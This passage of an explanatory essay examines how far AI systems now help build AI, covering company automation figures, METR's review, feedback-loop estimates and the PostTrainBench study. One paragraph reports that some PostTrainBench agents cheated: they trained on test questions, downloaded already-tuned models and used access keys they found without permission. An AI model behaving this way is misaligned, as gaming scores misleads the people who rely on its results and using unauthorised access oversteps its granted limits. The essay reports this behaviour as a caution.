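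He has also used pretrained models to choose tasks. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Clune introduced OMNI, in which a language model judges whether a new task would be interesting given what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised random tasks, or tasks chosen only because the agent was making progress on them. OMNI partly answers the question Clune had left open about rewards for environments by drawing on human text, in which people reveal what they find worth doing. Clune later co-authored the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agent also runs on a pretrained model. He still aims for an algorithm that generates AI, and has lectured on "Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models", but he no longer relies on starting from scratch.

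### AI systems that do AI research

In a more practical version of this idea, companies now have foundation models do much of the work of building the next model, including writing training code, running experiments and analysing the results. If a company fully automated this work, each model could design its successor, a process called *recursive self-improvement*.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

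We can learn more about research itself from three of Anthropic's experiments. In one, Claude was given code that trains a small model and had to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Like AlphaEvolve's problems, the task suits AI because it has a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

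Another experiment gave several Claude agents an open research problem, which was how to get a strong model to perform well when only a weaker model supervises its training. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

gap closed = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60% and training on correct answers gives 80%, a result of 70% closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic deploys, so the agents may have found a method that worked mainly in the setting where they could measure it.

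Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

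These two rates can be combined. If people choose badly at a fraction *q* of decisions and well at the rest, the model would win

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the time, which passes one half only when *q* exceeds about 68%. Unless researchers take a wrong turn at more than two thirds of their decisions, their judgement is still better on average, at least according to this judge. The model could already be useful as a second opinion, because a researcher can ignore its bad suggestions.

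### Two measures of automation

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The levels that matter most at present are:

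- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. "Leading" research ordinarily includes deciding what to study, but in an AL4 task a person may make that decision first.

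Anthropic built the index from its own records, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Small errors of judgement wouldn't erase the rise from below 1% to 26%, but a change in what staff write down, or in how readily the rating model uses the word "leads", could account for part of it.

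OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached a different goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. This measure ignores results, so an eight-hour run that fails adds as much as one that succeeds.

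More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. Researchers were each running more experiments, though OpenAI adds that its computing power had also grown significantly.

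Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agree that AI does a growing share of the execution, while people still choose the problems and judge which results matter. Anthropic argues that this reliance on people may be less of a limit than it sounds, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from a new idea like the Transformer. Neither company's measure shows whether the resulting models have broader competence.

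### Whether AI speeds up research overall

Speeding up one part of a process moves the delay to the parts that haven't changed. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain as

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where *f* is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how much faster that part becomes. If two thirds of the time goes on work that AI makes four times faster, research as a whole goes twice as fast. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, the overall speedup could not exceed three. Anthropic has already met this effect, because people there now have more code to review than they can easily handle.

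People's own estimates are a poor guide to the overall gain. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR made a similar objection to survey evidence in an Anthropic risk report. It added that research could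 accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), recalls that the later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 times or more.

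The most thorough outside review came in November. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. According to Mowshowitz, the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, the uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

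METR's doubling doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower figure, because they answer different questions. Let the earlier rate of progress be 1 and the current rate 2. If AI's help accounts for a share *a* of the increase, progress without that help would now run at 2 − *a*, so AI multiplies the rate by

2 / (2 − *a*)

If AI accounts for just over half of the increase, it makes progress about 1.33 times as fast. The rest of the increase could come from more computing power, more staff or better ideas. AI doubles the rate by itself only if it accounts for all of the increase.

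Outsiders can't check most of this. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, that this evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The review is still much better evidence than a company's self-assessment, because METR saw the data and drew its own conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff also hadn't expected the review to point to a substantial acceleration.

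How much progress appears to have accelerated also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. Including unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A single jump could come from one good idea or one very large training run, but if AI were helping with everything, we would expect a lasting increase in speed.

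### Whether the gains feed on themselves

An AI that improves AI could produce a feedback loop, in which each better model does better research. The loop also has a brake, because easy improvements get used up. Let *I* be all the research done so far, and suppose that the efficiency of AI software, *S*, grows as

S = I^r

A higher *r* means research produces more improvement. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *S*. To double *S* again, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but research now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

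Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence on *r* in 2025. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter |

Progress accelerates without further help if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. The estimated range includes values above and below 1, so nobody can confidently predict from it which will happen. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and that experiments never wait for computing power. Neither is true yet, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

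Even a strong feedback loop wouldn't guarantee broad competence. In this formula, *S* measures how efficiently software turns computation into capability. An AI could keep getting more efficient at programming and mathematics, which speed up the loop, without getting better at advising a grieving customer or repairing a boiler. Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI research to transfer to the rest of science, but training in mathematics has carried over unevenly to other fields.

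### Agents that train other models

The most direct test of AI-built AI is to give an agent an untrained or partly trained model and see how much the agent can improve it. PostTrainBench (2026), by Ben Rank, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues, ran this test with four small pretrained models of at most 4 billion parameters. In each run, an agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which covered subjects including mathematics, programming, science and health. The agents could search the web, collect data and choose their own training methods.

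The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had tuned to follow instructions averaged 51.1%. Those developers had used far more computation and human effort, so the result shows that an agent couldn't reproduce their work with far fewer resources, but not how people would have done with the same ten hours.

In some cases the agents' models outscored the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google had tuned its model for many uses, while the agent had trained for only one benchmark. A fairer test of breadth would run the agent's model on the other six benchmarks. If its scores there fell, the agent would have turned a general model into a specialist, much as imitation training on mathematics damaged a model's ability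 to follow instructions.

Some agents also cheated. They trained on the test questions, downloaded a model someone else had already tuned, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Any search will exploit gaps in its scoring rule, but an agent with internet access can find many more than AutoML-Zero could. People who rely on such agents therefore need to check how they achieved an improvement as well as how large it is.

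These agents ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026, which newer models have surpassed, so the 28-point gap is probably a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. But the difference between tuning for one benchmark and tuning for general use doesn't depend on the model's age.

### Separating breadth from speed

When a company uses AI to help build a better model, the AI could have three effects. It could make the model more broadly competent than people would have made it with the same resources. It could let the company build much the same model sooner. Or it could raise the model's scores only in fields where a computer can check the answers, because those are the fields where AI agents can run experiments unattended.

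All three would look alike on most charts of progress. Suppose a company uses AI to reach in June a level it had expected to reach in December. If people would have built an equally broad model by December without AI, then AI only sped up the work. AI might still seem to have made the model more capable, because the June model would beat any that people could have built by then. At least from what is public, METR's review can't separate these effects. Part of its evidence was progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which mainly tracks scores on a shared set of tasks.

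An experiment could separate them. Two teams would start with the same pretrained model and data. One would use AI research agents and the other wouldn't. Outsiders would test both teams' models on unseen tasks, some with answers that a computer can check and some that need expert judgement. The experiment would make the comparison twice, once at a fixed deadline and once after both teams had used the same amount of computing power, however long that took:

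| Effect of AI help | At the same deadline | After equal computing, with no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Broader model | AI-assisted team leads on both kinds of task | AI-assisted team still leads on both |
| Same model, sooner | AI-assisted team leads on both kinds of task | No difference |
| Better checkable scores | AI-assisted team leads only on checkable tasks | AI-assisted team leads only on checkable tasks |

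Real results could mix these patterns. For example, AI help might bring the whole model forward by three months and also give it a lasting advantage in programming. The teams would need to repeat the work several times, because even two human teams with identical resources would rarely produce equally good models.

No company has published such an experiment with a frontier model, and one is unlikely because the company would have to keep a team from using its best AI tools for months. METR ran into this problem even on a small scale when it tried to repeat its study of programmers. Many didn't want to do tasks without AI, so the people and tasks left in the study were unrepresentative.

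Smaller ablations each cover part of the question. Anthropic's research on weak supervisors compared agents with people on one problem, but the agents had about ten times as many working hours, and the main difference was in a computer-checkable score. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained less without self-improvement in its search, though all the tests involved programming. Controlled studies of synthetic data kept the amount of training fixed, which removes the effect of speed, and found that generated text improved some abilities and slightly weakened others. The Minecraft experiment removed human data instead of AI help and showed how much the result depended on that data.

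The existing evidence best supports the claim that AI help speeds up AI development. METR's estimate, the share of code that Claude writes and the growth in experiments all indicate a speedup, though its size is uncertain. There is also good evidence that AI help raises scores that can be checked, since AI agents excel at tasks with a fixed measure of success. There is little evidence that it makes a model broader than it would otherwise have become.

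Speed could still lead to breadth indirectly. Anthropic reports that its staff now do work that nobody would have had time for. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A company could use AI in the same way to build practice environments for hundreds of occupations that it would otherwise have ignored, which would make the resulting model broader. In the proposed experiment, this would produce a lasting lead if human time were limited as well as computing power, as it is in practice. But the company would still have to choose breadth over a higher score in programming.

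### Combining the two branches

Triguero and colleagues advised developers to combine foundation models with AI-powered methods, but offered no experiments to support this. Other researchers' experiments provide evidence on parts of that advice. The Minecraft agent and the hybrid tuner Centaur each did better than their components did alone. Adding AI can also worsen performance, as it did in many of the teams of agents and in training on generated textbooks alone.

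AI research agents combine the branches more completely, because the outer algorithm and the system it improves are both foundation models. Under the removal test, people could still build a broad model without the AI researchers, as they did for years, though more slowly. Removing pretraining on human data would take away the model's breadth and also the company's AI researchers. AI-built AI in its current form therefore adds to foundation models rather than competing with them.

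That could change if AI learned to generate tasks that took a model well beyond what people have written down. Absolute Zero's self-made tasks are a small step in that direction, but they are limited to programming. Clune's third pillar remains the least finished, and a claim to greater breadth would have to rest on it.

For now, combinations have the most to offer where further pretraining doesn't help. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, even though it had already read more than any person could. A model that reads a company handbook today must read it again tomorrow unless another part of the system stores what it learned. A reliable method for continual learning would broaden a model in a way that more text cannot.
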